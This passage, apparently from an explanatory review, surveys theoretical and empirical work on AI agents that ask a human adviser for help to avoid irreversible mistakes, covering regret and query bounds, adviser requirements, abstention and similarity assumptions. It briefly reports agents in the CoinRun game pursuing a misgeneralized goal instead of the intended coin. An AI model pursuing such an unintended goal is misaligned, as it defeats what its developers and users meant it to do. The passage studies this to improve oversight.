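3. otherwise takes the proposed action, and occasionally asks anyway to update the weights.

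The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the distance rule limits the added risk of each mistake to L·r. If the dial's readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, L = 1, and constants are ignored, the agent asks about 34,000 questions in a million steps. It makes about 360 mistakes, each adding at most 0.001 to the risk, so the total added risk is at most 0.36. In a run of a trillion steps, it asks on about 0.1% of steps, and the limit on the total added risk falls to 0.02 because the agent knows the run's length in advance and chooses a smaller r.

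The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward in a Markov decision process with traps while asking for help less and less often. The 2025 paper proves that it can under similar assumptions, even with infinitely many states. An agent can lose at most all T rewards of the run through a mistake, so an agent with a total added risk of 0.02 loses at most about 0.02 per step. Regret here compares separate runs of the agent and the adviser from the same starting state, so it includes the lasting loss from falling into the pit.

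Ignoring logarithms and other factors, both the regret and the number of questions are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is how many numbers describe each situation. When n is 1, this is T^(3/4). When n is 10, the formula gives questions on 53% of steps in a run of a million steps and 29% in a run of a trillion. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely sublinear when n is large.

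| | Delegative agent | Pessimistic agent | Agent that asks in unfamiliar situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the adviser must be like | Never enters a trap, and acts optimally with probability above ε in every state | Follows a policy in a known countable class | Follows a policy in a known learnable class, with answers that carry over to similar situations |
| What the agent's performance is compared with | The optimal policy from the start | The adviser, from the agent's current history | The adviser, in a separate run from the same start |
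| Number of questions | Of order H^(1/4) | A vanishing share of steps, at no known rate | Of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |

### What the adviser has to know

One objection is that someone must already know where the traps are. Kosoy's condition is the most demanding because it covers every state, including those the adviser would never have entered alone. An adviser who makes one fatal mistake in 10,000 actions does not satisfy it.

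Kosoy replies that the knowledge needed for any task a person can accomplish already exists, but it is hard to transfer to the agent because much of it is intuitive and difficult to write down. An adviser can pass it on by acting. Cohen and Hutter add that avoiding a trap is easier than recognising one. A supervisor who watches an agent and steps in when necessary has to see that an unfamiliar plan will end badly, whereas an adviser who acts in the agent's place may stay out of danger by never trying anything so complicated.

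Plaut and colleagues allow an imperfect adviser in both papers, but their guarantee is only as good as the adviser. An agent can trivially match an adviser who is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. In the 2024 paper, they write that high-stakes applications should have an adviser who is almost always safe, and that where none exists, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether".

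### When nobody answers

These agents also need an answer before they act. Plaut and colleagues imagine it coming from a doctor who supervises AI surgeons, or a backup driver in a self-driving car. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) acknowledge that supervising every system may be impractical, and study an agent that can abstain instead.

At each step the agent sees an input and either does nothing, for a reward of 0, or follows a policy it already has. The policy's reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. This reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, and it is positive at one familiar input. The agent tries the policy only where a mistake would be tolerable, and stops using it in regions where it has proved harmful. If the inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, the agent's expected regret is sublinear, though the bound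 grows exponentially with the number of features.

Caution does not help if every input is far from the familiar one. Suppose L = 1, the run lasts 1,000 steps, and every input is at a distance of 1,000. Following the policy might give 1 every time or −999 every time. Trying it once loses 999 in the bad case, and never trying it loses 1,000 in the good case, so the agent risks a large loss either way, as with the two doors. The method also requires that doing nothing is always safe, which is not true for a car in moving traffic.

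Help can also come after the mistake. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) considers cases such as a robot arm that pushes an object off a table and cannot pick it up again. The agent learns to detect and avoid such states, and asks for help if it enters one. The helper then makes recovery possible again, much as a reset does. In a set of continuous-control tasks, the agent needed less data and fewer interventions than existing methods.

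### Similarity as a kind of stability

An agent that asks for help only in unfamiliar situations has to recognize them. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which agents are meant to reach a coin but are known to learn a goal that matches the intended one only during training. Asking for help consistently improved performance. But methods that relied on the agent's internal state asked only after mistakes had happened, which would be too late if a mistake were fatal. Further tests suggested that this internal state did not represent the coin at all. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for agents that must decide when to hand over control to an expert they did not encounter in training.

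The theorems assume that this difficulty has been solved. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs exact distances between states, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. They also acknowledge that building such a detector remains a major open problem.

Local generalization also rules out sudden changes in what is safe. Suppose the threshold on the dial is 0.5 and the wrong door is always fatal. Readings of 0.499 and 0.501 are almost identical but call for opposite doors, so the assumption fails unless L is enormous. Plaut and colleagues reply with the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, a good description of the scans would place a spot of 3 mm far from one of 3.1 mm. The agent needs to know only the distances this description implies, not the description itself. Plaut and colleagues also show in the 2024 paper that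 some such assumption is necessary. If every departure from the adviser's action were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, and they prove that this is impossible in general, even with a learnable class of policies.

The assumption also applies across time. The adviser's policy is fixed, and an answer from step 10 has to be almost as safe in a similar situation at step 1,000,000. Cohen and Hutter raise this problem with simpler methods of learning from an adviser, since in a changing environment an action the adviser once took in a state may no longer be safe there. An adviser removes the need for mistakes to be reversible, but Plaut and colleagues' agents still need a stable relation between situations and safe actions.

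The description of each situation can include the time. If the safe colour depends on the hour of the day, the agent can then learn the pattern, as it could with the levers that swapped payoffs at every step. Learning is harder if what is safe keeps changing at a steady rate, because the time coordinate then has to cover a range proportional to T for the assumption to hold with a fixed L. The bound on the number of questions is multiplied by the nth power of that range, so it exceeds T and no longer rules out asking at every step. Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids this problem because its hypotheses can describe how the environment changes, but it needs a prior that includes the right description and a posterior that may be impossible to compute in practice.
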